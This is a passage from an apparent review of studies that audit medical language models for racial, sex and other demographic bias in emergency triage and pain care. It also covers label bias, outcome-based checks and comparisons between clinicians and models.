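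The table also shows why auditors should test sex and race together. GPT-4o mini put White women 0.29 of a level ahead of White men, a large effect, but gave Black women and Black men the same average. An audit of patients of only one race would have missed that the effect of sex differed by race.

### Children's triage and the effect of any added phrase

In October 2026, Aljohani and colleagues reported on ten open models, which hospitals can run on their own computers. To each of 352 real visits by children and 245 practice cases in the style of the ESI handbook, they added one phrase at a time about the child's background. They dropped one model because it gave the same answer on all five runs in only 3.7% of cases. Across all the phrases, the other nine changed their answers between 5% and 41% of the time, despite instructions to ignore race, insurance, housing and similar details.

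Most of these changes are weak evidence of discrimination. Qwen2.5-7B changed 15.9% of its answers when the phrase described the child as White, and 19.0% when it described the child as Black. The net shift toward less urgent levels was 1.7 percentage points for White children and 2.0 for Black children. That 0.3-point difference is far too small to distinguish from chance with 352 cases.

Language and housing had much clearer effects. Qwen2.5-7B moved a net 9.4% of children to a less urgent level when they were described as speaking English, and a net 8.2% to a more urgent level when they were described as needing an interpreter. The gap between children with stable housing and those without was about 31 points, and again the disadvantaged children got the more urgent levels. The ESI doesn't make housing a reason for a more urgent level, though a nurse might reasonably worry about sending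 a sick child back to the street.

Using a larger or medically trained model did not reliably help. MedGemma-27B-IT, which Google built for medicine, changed 41% of its answers, often by more than one level. It gave identical answers when Aljohani and colleagues reran the same prompts, so random variation does not explain the changes. The model may change its answers in response to any extra text.

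### Pain care

Young and Matthews's November 2026 audit of pain care is the strongest evidence that models can treat patients similarly. They tested 17 models in 24 setups, varying details such as whether a model reasoned before it answered, and collected 58,080 responses. The main test used 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. In each case, the model rates the patient's pain and decides whether to offer an opioid and at what dose.

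The researchers compared White men with seven other combinations of race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing across the full set. On the Q-Pain cases, no group's average pain rating differed from White men's by more than 0.17 points on the ten-point scale. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

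Six differences survived a correction within a single model, and all favored Black patients. The largest in practical terms came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on. It offered an opioid in 84% of responses for White men, and about ten percentage points more often for Black men and Black women. This matters to a hospital using that model, however many other models the researchers tested. But the difference appeared only when the case stated the patient's race. When a name conveyed it, no group differed from White men by more than five points.

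Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. When the patient was a White man, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. Gemma 3 12B chose the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when run on a commercial service than when run as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. An audit of one setup is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the model has the same name.

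The cases limit what we can conclude about opioids, because the clinician's reference answer for all 50 is to offer the drug at the low dose. In 9 of the 17 setups tested on these cases, the models offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered it to them more often. The test also can't show whether a model refuses an opioid more readily to some patients when refusal is correct.

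### Doubt and blame in clinical notes

A model can ignore a patient's race and still respond to how a clinician describes the patient. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They kept the medical facts fixed and changed the wording. For example, a patient "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note but is "insisting" that the pain is 10/10 in the stigmatizing one.

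Stigmatizing notes led to less intensive care, such as a weaker painkiller or no referral. One stigmatizing sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Language expressing doubt about symptoms affected treatment most. Varying name, age, race and sex across 128 versions of each case had much smaller effects than the wording did.

The wording may sometimes give information a clinician would use. A note that a patient "frequently overuses oxycodone" is more worrying than one saying he sometimes needs more than prescribed. Less intensive care also isn't always worse. But the result points to a weakness in identity swaps. If clinicians write notes that express doubt more often about Black patients, a model that reads those notes could undertreat Black patients and still pass every test that changes only the word "Black".

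### Prompts, blinding and retraining

Hiding the patient's identity is the simplest remedy. The man's and woman's versions of a case become the same text, so a counterfactual audit can't show a gap between them, but the model may still respond to indirect clues such as medications.

Blinding can also make a model less accurate. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews measured agreement with nurses on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The blind prompt barely changed Gemini's score, from 0.60 to 0.58, but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.54 to 0.45 and Nemotron's from 0.44 to 0.21. Because that prompt also removed age, hiding only name and sex might reduce agreement less.

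The researchers also tested prompts that told the models to ignore demographics or to reason step by step. The next table shows the net gap against women under each prompt, again calculated from the flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.5 | −4.2 | −3.5 |
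| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −1.8 | −1.0 | −3.4 |

The fairness instruction helped Gemini, did almost nothing for DeepSeek and gave GPT-4.1-Nano a gap of about four points against men. Step-by-step reasoning roughly doubled DeepSeek's gap. Gemini put 93% of patients in level 1, so its zero in the last column isn't a success. That clustering might partly reflect how the researchers' software cut off or read the longer answers.

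Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made Claude 3 Sonnet's differences by sex and race statistically insignificant, although GPT-4o mini still showed differences by race. Huang and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the effect of stigmatizing language but didn't remove it. Asking a model to rewrite the note neutrally before making a decision worked less well. A hospital can't assume that a prompt that helps one model will help another.

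Retraining looks more promising. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on handbook-style cases and about 117,000 cases labeled with nurses' triage levels. Adding a phrase about the patient's background then changed the model's answers 5.3% of the time, down from 16.0%. The retrained model chose a more urgent level every time they added that the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply become insensitive to new information. But training on nurses' levels can teach a model their mistakes. If it learns to undertriage a complaint that is more common in one group, changing the patient's identity would not reveal this.

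### Why the results conflict

The audits differ greatly in how small a gap they can detect. *EQUITRIAGE* had more than 9,000 pairs, enough to detect DeepSeek's 4.4-point gap easily. The pain audit had 50 main cases, and its results for opioid offers could not rule out differences of up to about 16 points in every comparison, so it could have missed a gap like DeepSeek's. Models that behave similarly could therefore show "significant bias" in triage and "no significant difference" in pain care.

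The effect of a patient's identity also depends on the decision the model is asked to make. In the pain audit, the medical details explained at least 79% of the variation in each model's ratings on the Q-Pain cases, which left little room for identity to affect them. Triage leaves more room because many cases are close calls between two levels. Decisions about mental health assessment may leave even more room for assumptions, since the case often has nothing to do with mental health.

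How a case signals race may also matter. All six differences that favored Black patients in the pain audit came from cases that stated the patient's race, as we would expect if training makes models careful about explicit labels. Young and Matthews didn't test this explanation, but it could also help explain why models in the audits by Omar and by Lee rated Black patients as more urgent.

Newer models may be less biased in these tests. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review of earlier studies, found widespread gender and racial bias. In one study it covers, GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and 62.3% of Black patients. Young and Matthews note that GPT-2 and GPT-3 also treated groups differently on the Q-Pain cases, where the newer models mostly did not. But the studies differed in method as well as in the models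 tested, so newer models may not explain all of the improvement. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, found that bias varied by model and task, and that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

There is little evidence about models released in the second half of 2026. The pain audit includes Beam, an open model that Reflection AI released in October. Beam rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's when the case stated their race, but its ratings did not differ significantly when the case gave only a name. The audit's models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were older and smaller ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is weak evidence about those companies' best current models.

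### When models favor disadvantaged patients

Hospital records mostly show nurses giving Black patients less urgent triage levels than White patients. Several models gave Black patients more urgent levels instead. If the ideal is the same answer for identical cases, this is still bias. A model that moves Black patients up the queue because of their race moves other patients down, including some who are sicker.

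The human-baseline standard gives a less clear answer. GPT-4o mini's gap of 0.46 of a level looks worse than the nurses' 0.16, although the nurses' figure may include real differences in illness. But if the test is only whether Black patients do worse than White patients, GPT-4o mini passes and the nurses fail. Anyone using the human baseline needs to decide in advance whether a gap favoring Black patients counts. It should, because otherwise a model could pass with any amount of bias against White patients.

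A model's lean toward Black patients is a poor way to correct undertriage by nurses, because the models' gaps vary with the prompt and can disappear when a name replaces a label. The lean might work as a correction if it matched the nurses' bias in size and applied to the same complaints, but nothing in these audits suggests that it does.

The models' recommendations for marginalized patients can be worse even when they are more intensive. Invasive procedures carry risks, and a gay man with chest pain who gets a mental health assessment he doesn't need may wait longer for a heart test or find that staff take his pain less seriously.

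### Comparisons with clinicians

None of the six main audits described here tested clinicians on identity-swapped versions of the same cases. Omar and colleagues had physicians' reference answers, and the pain audit had a clinician's answer to each Q-Pain case. *EQUITRIAGE* and the audits by Lee and by Aljohani had triage levels from nurses' records or the ESI handbook. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which stigmatizing notes affected doctors' decisions, but they didn't test doctors on the cases in their own study.

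## Checking human and model decisions against patient outcomes

Several audits in the previous section measured a model's accuracy by how often it matched the triage level a nurse had recorded. This method is easy because hospitals already have those records, but it counts every nurse's decision as correct. The nurses' error rate is then zero in every patient group, so no model can make fewer errors than they do or have a smaller gap in error rates between groups. To compare nurses with a model, an auditor needs a measure that depends on neither, and the obvious candidate is what later happened to the patient.

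### How agreement with nurses hides their bias

Suppose 100 White and 100 Black patients all need level 2. Nurses give that level to 90 of the White patients and 80 of the Black patients, and put the rest in level 3. One model copies the nurses' decisions exactly. Another correctly gives all 200 patients level 2.

| | Model that copies the nurses | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with nurses, White patients | 100% | 90% |
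| Agreement with nurses, Black patients | 100% | 80% |
| White patients undertriaged | 10 | 0 |
| Black patients undertriaged | 20 | 0 |

An auditor who has only the nurses' levels can fill in just the first two rows. The copy looks perfect, and equally accurate for both groups. The correct model looks worse, and seems to overtriage Black patients twice as often as White patients. A developer who then adjusted that model to agree more with the nurses would train the nurses' bias into it.

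Researchers call this problem label bias. A label is the recorded answer that a model learns from or that an auditor scores it against. Label bias arises when the label is a worse stand-in for the truth in one group than in another.

The real gap between groups is probably much smaller than in this example. In the California records, the rates of undertriage for Black and White patients differed by about one percentage point, which would barely change an agreement score. Ordinary mistakes affect the score more. In the study of a million children's visits, nurses chose the level the researchers defined as correct only about a third of the time, so a model that always chose that level would have agreed with the nurses no more often. Low agreement with nurses in *EQUITRIAGE* therefore doesn't by itself prove that the models were poor at triage.

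News reports can present agreement with staff as accuracy. Healthcare Dive reported that a language model "correctly" picked the more urgent of two emergency patients in 89% of pairs. The correct answer seems to have been whichever patient the staff had rated as more urgent. If staff had underrated the more urgent patient and ranked the other higher, a model that picked the more urgent one would have been marked wrong.

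### Costs in place of illness

The best-known example of label bias comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for a program of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The model predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

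The researchers compared the model's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were sicker, on average, than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically identified a patient for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 compared with $7,540). Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have understated their needs, and an auditor who checked the predictions against actual bills would have found nothing wrong.

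Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors had a chance to correct the score. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw further information and considered whether each patient would benefit from the program. Yet Black patients made up only 18.2% of the program. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same patients, but 18.2% is much closer to 17.7% than to 46.5%, so the doctors probably corrected little of the bias.

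Changing the label had a much larger effect. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to replace cost with a label that combined cost and the number of chronic conditions. The new label reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

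### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

A clinician's judgment can be a biased label too. Slides from the US National Academies summarize a 2021 study of knee pain by Pierson, Cutler and colleagues. Black patients in the study had severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that comes from decades-old research on White British patients. If two patients have the same grade but one is in more pain, a doctor may blame the difference on something outside the knee, such as stress.

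Pierson and colleagues trained a model on about 25,000 X-ray records to predict patients' reported pain, then tested it on 1,295 other people. The gap in pain between Black patients and the rest was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. It shrank to 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, and to 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the model. The grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the model for 43%. The X-rays seem to contain signs of painful damage that the grading scale misses and that are more common in Black patients.

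The model also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, which is good evidence against the explanation that it inferred race from the X-rays and simply predicted more pain for Black patients. Versions trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap about half as much as versions trained on a diverse group of the same size.

The model left more than half the gap unexplained and accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. The study did not test whether patients with high model scores would benefit from surgery.

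An auditor who scored this model against radiologists' grades would have counted its improvements on those grades as errors. Such audits are likely to remain common because, according to the slides from the National Academies, every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's reading, while X-rays paired with patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find. The same problem arises with chest X-ray models when radiologists' readings serve as the correct answers.

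### Training a model to imitate nurses

If a model trained on nurses' decisions learns their bias, an auditor can study that bias by testing the model. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues tried this in Bordeaux (*A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, 2025). This is the French study that Young and Matthews compared with *EQUITRIAGE*.

The researchers used records of 144,888 adult visits to Bordeaux University Hospital. They trained a language model on half of them to predict the nurse's triage level from the vital signs, complaint and notes. A second model then rewrote the other half, changing only the patient's sex. The researchers left out pregnancies and other cases that would make no sense with the sex changed, and compared the predicted levels for the two versions of each remaining case.

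The prediction changed in 8.4% of pairs. Changing the patient from a man to a woman made the predicted level less urgent in 4.9% of pairs and more urgent in 3.6%, a net shift of 1.3 percentage points toward less urgent levels after rounding. Changing the patient from a woman to a man produced a net shift of 0.8 points toward more urgent levels, so both results put women at a disadvantage.

The study's abstract gives the gap as 2.1%, the sum of 1.3 and 0.8. The main text uses the net gap as defined earlier, which is the average over all the pairs, or about 1.1 points. That net gap is smaller than the gaps for Gemini and DeepSeek in *EQUITRIAGE*, though the cases and the triage scale were different.

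Guerra-Adames and colleagues also tested the method on Boston records and found a net gap of about 2.2 points. The notes in those records came from discharge summaries, which staff write after the visit. The researchers searched the notes for sections that would not be relevant at triage, but the model's input may still have included information the triage nurse could not have known.

### Whether the bias belongs to the nurses

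The imitation might have a bias of its own. Let n be the nurses' true net gap, s the share of it that the model learned, and m any gap that the model or the method added. Then:

measured gap = s × n + m

A measured gap of 1.1 points isn't enough to determine n. If the model copied the nurses' bias exactly and added none of its own, n would also be 1.1. If half the measured gap came from the model, n would be about 0.55. If the model added no bias but learned only half of the nurses' bias, n would be 2.2.

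Language models learn from general text before they are trained on triage, and that text could be a source of m. To check, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained another model from scratch on the Bordeaux records alone. One of their two measures of asymmetry between the sexes stayed almost the same, at about 1 point. The other fell from 1.0 to 0.4 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the general text rather than the hospital's records.

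The rewriting itself could also have produced the gap. In one test, the researchers removed the separate field for sex and changed only the notes. Men rewritten as women moved a net 10.3 points toward more urgent levels, and women rewritten as men moved 12.3 points in the same direction. An effect of sex should push the two groups in opposite directions, so most of this shift must come from the rewriting. In the main test the two groups did move in opposite directions, as an effect of sex would predict, but the gap of 1.1 points is small compared with the shifts that rewriting can cause.

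The best evidence that the bias came from the nurses is that it varied with the nurse's sex, which was included in the model's input. The gap against women appeared in visits triaged by female nurses and was close to zero in visits triaged by male nurses. A prejudice learned from general text, or an accidental effect of rewriting, would be unlikely to produce that pattern. However, male nurses handled only about a fifth of the visits, so the estimate for them is less precise.

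In a further check, the researchers removed all signs of sex from the Boston records and retrained the model. The difference between men's and women's average predicted levels disappeared, but this doesn't show whether the nurses or the model had caused it, because it would have disappeared either way. Agreement with the nurses' levels did not fall (it went from 0.60 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect). If a patient's sex had strongly influenced the nurses, a model without that information should have been worse at predicting their decisions. The effect of sex must therefore be small, and agreement scores are too crude to detect a bias of that size.

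The method can also underestimate bias, because any bias in how the nurse wrote up the complaint stays in the record after the swap.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues acknowledge that their model may amplify or distort the nurses' bias, and they don't treat the result as proof of what nurses do at the bedside. They multiply the 1.1% by the number of emergency visits in France to estimate about 110,000 less urgent ratings for women each year, but advise readers to give that number little weight. They propose asking clinicians to triage the original and swapped notes without knowing the patient's sex. Until someone does that, the Bordeaux figure is suggestive evidence of a small bias against women and a poor human baseline.

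### An audit that used outcomes

When a model's answer changes in a counterfactual audit, outcomes can help show which answer was wrong. Suppose a model ranks a patient first in the queue, but moves him behind another patient when his notes mention schizophrenia. If he later needed intensive care and the other patient went home, the second ranking was worse.

In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) used patient outcomes to judge changes in the triage priority that language models assigned. According to Young and Matthews' pain audit, the study found that psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance status did not.

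Outcomes also help settle whether a difference is justified, which is the hardest part of applying the ideal standard. A psychiatric history may be medically relevant, since some psychiatric drugs affect the heart. If a model used that history well, its ranking should match patients' later needs better on average. Harmful changes to the ranking suggest that the model used the history badly.

The finding fits the audit by Huang and colleagues, in which a doubtful tone in the notes affected models more than race did. In the children's triage audit, mentioning unstable housing led to more urgent triage levels. This may seem to conflict with the finding, but more urgent levels can also do harm by delaying other patients.

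As with stigmatizing language, the result for race doesn't rule out harm to Black patients, whose records may mention homelessness or frequent visits more often. An auditor would also need to compare error rates for real Black and White patients, with all the differences in their records left in.

### Outcomes that depend on doctors

Many outcomes are human decisions, and hospital admission is the most common example. Suppose 100 men and 100 women arrive with the same illness, and 50 in each group need a bed. Doctors admit all 50 of the men but only 40 of the women. A model trained to predict admission will learn a risk of 50% for men and 40% for women, and it will appear perfectly calibrated for both sexes when checked against admissions. A model that correctly gave both groups a 50% chance of needing a bed would appear to overestimate the women's risk.

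This objection applies to DeepSeek's good calibration in *EQUITRIAGE*, because Young and Matthews checked the models mainly against admission. Death depends less on a doctor's opinion than admission does, but few emergency patients die, so an audit based on deaths needs a very large number of visits. Such an audit also can't detect triage errors that cause only pain or delay.

### Patients with no recorded outcome

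If nobody tests a patient for a disease, the records usually show no disease. Suppose 50 men and 50 women in an emergency department are having heart attacks with unclear symptoms. Doctors order the test that reveals the heart attack for 45 of the men and 30 of the women. Triage nurses had rated 36 of those men and 24 of those women as urgent, and none of the untested patients.

| | Men | Women |
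|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in the records | 45 | 30 |
| Share of recorded heart attacks that nurses rated urgent | 80% | 80% |
| Actual heart attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Share of actual heart attacks that nurses rated urgent | 72% | 48% |

The nurses' triage looks equally good for both sexes in the records, although the nurses missed many more women than men. A model that gave the 20 undiagnosed women an urgent level would look worse than the nurses, because each of those women would count as a false alarm in the records.

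Auditors can find some of these cases by looking for patients who returned to a hospital or died within a few weeks. That requires records from more than one hospital, since a patient sent home from one may go to another. The only complete solution is to test a random sample of patients, including those whose doctors would not have ordered the test. This is expensive, and it is hard to justify when the test carries risks.

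A study can detect bias even when missing outcomes make it look smaller than it is. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), and so perhaps fewer chances to be diagnosed with a chronic illness. If some of their illnesses went unrecorded, the true gap in health at a given score was larger than the one the researchers found.

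### Treatment and hindsight

Treatment changes outcomes, which can make good triage look like overtriage. A patient with a severe asthma attack may get level 2, receive treatment within minutes and go home three hours later. A model that gave the same patient level 4 would seem to have been right, because nothing bad happened. Counting the treatments a patient needed, as Sax and colleagues did for the California records, avoids part of this problem, but the measure then depends again on the doctor's judgment.

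A bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that outcomes don't reflect what the nurse knew at the time. A patient with a mild headache and normal vital signs may turn out to have bleeding around the brain, which most nurses would reasonably have missed. Over thousands of visits, such misses should affect each group about equally, unless a disease is harder to recognize in one group. If women's heart attacks more often begin with vague symptoms, nurses and models could both miss more heart attacks in women even when they use the available information sensibly.

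Each outcome is flawed in a different way, so an auditor can score the nurses and the model against several, such as intensive care, return visits and death. A model that has a smaller gap between groups than the nurses on admission alone may only be predicting doctors' admission habits. A smaller gap on all of these outcomes is harder to explain away, particularly if the model also misses fewer patients in every group.

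## Clinicians and models tested on the same cases

The most direct way to find out whether a model is less biased than clinicians is to give both the same cases, change the patients' identities in the same way and compare how much each one's answers change. Few published studies do anything close to this. Most of those that do reuse clinicians' answers from earlier experiments and test models from 2023 and 2024, since replaced by newer ones. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, but new studies could easily repeat their mistakes.

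### Nineteen published cases and two chatbots

Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, collected 19 cases from earlier experiments on clinicians. The right care in each case did not depend on the patient's sex, race or income. In May 2023 they entered each version of each case into ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, saved the first answer, and compared it with the clinicians' answers.

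Some of the chatbots' answers look like blatant discrimination. One chatbot recommended thrombolysis for a White man but not for a Black man, a Hispanic man or a White woman, and was uncertain about Black and Hispanic women. The other chatbot could not assess any of the six.

Asking a model about each patient only once is not enough to show bias. Suppose a model recommends thrombolysis half the time, whoever the patient is. If we ask it once about each of six patients, the chance of six identical answers is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. The other 97% of the time, the model would appear to treat some patients differently even though it is unbiased.

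The clinicians' results were proportions of many people, so they were not in the same units as the models'. They also show less bias than we might expect. The article tabulates five of the 19 cases. Four of those varied race, and clinicians did not favor White patients in any of the four. About 40% of physicians who saw a Black man thought he was very likely to have coronary artery disease, compared with about 30% of those who saw a White man. For lupus, an immune disease, 84% of clinicians diagnosed it in a Black man and 78% in a White man.

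Two of the human figures may not be treatment rates. Kim and colleagues report that 114 of 220 clinicians (52%) recommended thrombolysis for a Black man and 106 of 220 (48%) for a White man, which would be a small gap in Black patients' favor. But the two counts add up to 220, the total number of physicians in the coronary case, so they may instead show how that group was divided.

The other concerns severe acne. The table shows that 42.6% of clinicians recommended the drug isotretinoin for a man and 24.0% for a woman, the largest human gap of the five. But the underlying counts imply that about 190 clinicians saw the man and about 280 saw the woman. If about 190 saw each of them, the woman's figure would be roughly 35%, and the gap would shrink from 19 points to about 7. Isotretinoin can also cause severe birth defects, so some of the remaining gap may be justified caution.

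### Pain ratings and a press release

Deb and Rodman repeated the pain experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, so the human and model answers were at least on the same scale. In March 2024 they gave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro the cases that 222 medical trainees had rated. They created a "twin" of each trainee by telling the model the trainee's age, sex and year of training, and ran the prompts 25 times.

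Rodman's hospital then issued a press release, *All Too Human*, in which Mitchell (2024) wrote that Black patients "were underassessed for their pain" whether the rater was a human or a model. Deb and Rodman's paper does not report this result. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race, and Deb and Rodman write that the models rated pain similarly across racial groups. Ratings also did not differ significantly between raters, although the median was 8 for the trainees, 7 for GPT-4 and 6 for Gemini Pro.

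Deb and Rodman did find a link between race and false beliefs about biology, as in the original experiment. Raters who endorsed more false statements were less likely to give a Black patient a high pain rating, relative to a White patient. The odds ratio was 0.09, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.64.

The odds ratio of 0.09 seems to compare endorsing all 11 false statements with endorsing none. If so, each additional false statement endorsed lowers the odds by only about 20%. On average, Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements, the trainees 12% and GPT-4 9%.

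The paper concludes that the link was the same for humans and models. The evidence for this is thin because the published table includes no direct test of whether the racial pattern differed between them. The nearest test compares how false beliefs related to pain ratings in GPT-4 and in trainees. Its result has a plausible range from 0.00 to about 1,313, which is wide enough to include almost any difference between the two.

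### A case written for cardiologists

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) dealt better with random variation by giving GPT-4 each version of a case 200 times. Daugherty and colleagues had written the case to test whether cardiologists treat men and women differently.

GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important in 71% of runs for the man and 58% for the woman. The true gap is plausibly between 4 and 22 percentage points. The cardiologists showed no significant difference on that question, so GPT-4 looks more biased than they were.

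The result was the opposite for angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The cardiologists were significantly more likely to rate it as highly useful for the man, while GPT-4 always rated it intermediate for both patients. Because GPT-4 never gave a high rating, comparing high ratings could not reveal a gap between the patients. But its average score was slightly higher for the man, at 5.29 out of 10 compared with 5.02 for the woman.

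All 200 runs used the same case, so they don't show how GPT-4 treats men and women with other symptoms.

Zack and colleagues also borrowed eight cases that Haider and colleagues had used to test nurses for bias. They removed the patients' job titles, which the original cases had varied, and varied race and sex instead. GPT-4 agreed more strongly that White men were exaggerating their pain than that Black, Hispanic or Asian patients were. Because the nurses had answered different versions of the cases, we can't tell from this study whether they would have done the same.

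### Radiologists and a chest X-ray model

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison of error rates. They tested CheXzero, a model that interprets chest X-rays, against three board-certified radiologists on the same 666 images. They measured how often the model and the radiologists missed each condition in patients who had it, then compared the rates between patient groups.

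On three conditions examined in detail, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its gaps between groups were larger than theirs on all three, especially between White men and Black women. Its gaps were also larger on a set of 5,323 Vietnamese X-rays, which had no information on race. The model therefore fails the human-baseline standard, although a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might have bought it.

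The result for race is less certain than it appears. The 666 images come from a larger collection in which about 5% of images are of Black patients. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about 36 such images, and only some of those show any given condition. Missing one or two more patients could greatly change the rate.

Yang and colleagues report extremely small p-values, including one of about 10⁻⁹³ for race. A few dozen images can't provide evidence that strong. They resampled the images 1,000 times to estimate uncertainty, and their test seems to have counted each resample as new data.

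Label bias may also favor the radiologists, because other radiologists supplied the correct answers.

The radiologists may also have had less opportunity to be biased. In a separate test on 480 images, three radiologists did little better than chance at guessing a patient's race from an X-ray, while a simple classifier built on CheXzero's internal representation did much better. If the radiologists in the main comparison saw only the images, they would have had little basis for reacting to race. In practice, they would usually also have the patient's name and history.

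### Newer models

In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5-mini, a survey that 137 physicians had completed in 2017. The survey covered which preventive services, such as cancer screening or diet advice, a doctor would discuss during a visit. The researchers told the models to follow the guidelines of May 2017, which is a sensible way to use an old human baseline without penalizing a model for newer knowledge.

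The survey can't measure demographic bias because its two patients, a White woman and a Black man, also differed in age and illnesses. It does show that the models' ratings varied much less than the physicians'. Avnat and colleagues gave each model 137 invented physician profiles with different ages, sexes and types of practice, but the typical standard deviation on a five-point scale was still 0.40 to 0.55 for the models, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians. Running a model 137 times, even with a different invented doctor each time, is therefore no substitute for asking 137 doctors, and the same problem affects Deb and Rodman's twins.

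The models also tended to give the physicians' majority answer more often than the physicians themselves did. For several kinds of lifestyle advice, 38% of physicians said they would probably or definitely raise the subject, but the models gave those answers only 8.8% of the time.

This tendency could greatly increase or reduce a measured bias. Suppose 52% of nurses give a White patient level 2 and 48% give it to an identical Black patient. A model that always chooses the majority answer would give the White patient level 2 and the Black patient level 3 every time, so a 4-point gap would become a 100-point gap. If the nurses' figures were 90% and 80%, the model would give both patients level 2 and the gap would disappear. In a comparison on only a few cases, such a model could look far more or far less biased than the nurses.

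The large 2026 audits didn't test clinicians on the same identity-swapped cases, so they can't directly compare clinicians with models. Huang and colleagues write that models' response to stigmatizing notes closely mirrors the bias that a 2018 study documented in clinicians. This supports the claim that the two biases run in the same direction, but not that they are the same size.

### Why gaps from different studies can't be subtracted

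Without a direct comparison, subtracting a model's gap in an audit from a human gap in hospital records first requires putting both in the same units. Suppose a study of records finds that Black patients have 0.75 times White patients' odds of getting an urgent triage level, and that nurses give an urgent level to 40% of White patients.

Odds for White patients: 40 / 60 = 0.667

Odds for Black patients: 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.5

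Share of Black patients: 0.5 / 1.5 = 33.3%

Gap: 40 − 33.3 = 6.7 percentage points

The answer depends heavily on the starting share, often called the base rate.

| White patients given an urgent level | Black patients, at an odds ratio of 0.75 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 40% | 33.3% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 87.1% | 2.9 |

A model with a net gap of 3 points, like the one in the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, would look less biased than nurses if the base rate were 40%, but slightly more biased if it were 10% or 90%.

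Most published odds ratios are also adjusted, meaning they compare patients with similar recorded characteristics, so applying one to the overall base rate can give the wrong gap. Suppose half the patients have minor complaints and a 10% chance of an urgent level, and the other half have serious complaints and a 70% chance. The overall rate is 40%, and applying an odds ratio of 0.75 to it gives a gap of 6.7 points. Applying the same ratio to each half separately gives gaps of 2.3 and 6.4 points, for an average of 4.3.

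Other measures are harder to convert. A difference of 0.08 in the average triage level could mean that nurses moved 8 patients in 100 from level 2 to level 3, or the same number from level 4 to level 5. The share of patients in levels 1 and 2 would fall by 8 percentage points in the first case and stay the same in the second.

The two gaps measure different things, even in the same units. The 6.7 points from the records include nurses' bias, unrecorded differences in illness, and anything else that separates the groups. If 4 of those points came from unrecorded differences in illness and the other 2.7 from nurses' bias, the model with a 3-point gap would be slightly more biased than the nurses.

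The model's 3-point gap measures only its response to the changed name or label on the cases the auditor chose. It leaves out any harm from inaccurate oximeter readings or from doubtful wording that is more common in one group's notes. In a real emergency department, the model's total gap could be larger than 3 points, or smaller if those other effects ran the opposite way. A hospital therefore can't subtract 3 from 6.7 to find how much bias the model would remove.

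### How many clinicians a baseline needs

Experiments on clinicians produce gaps closer in kind to those from audits, but they need many participants. In the 2026 experiment with filmed patients, nurses undertriaged White actors in 18% of ratings and Hispanic actors in 24%. The number of ratings needed in each group to detect a true difference of that size is

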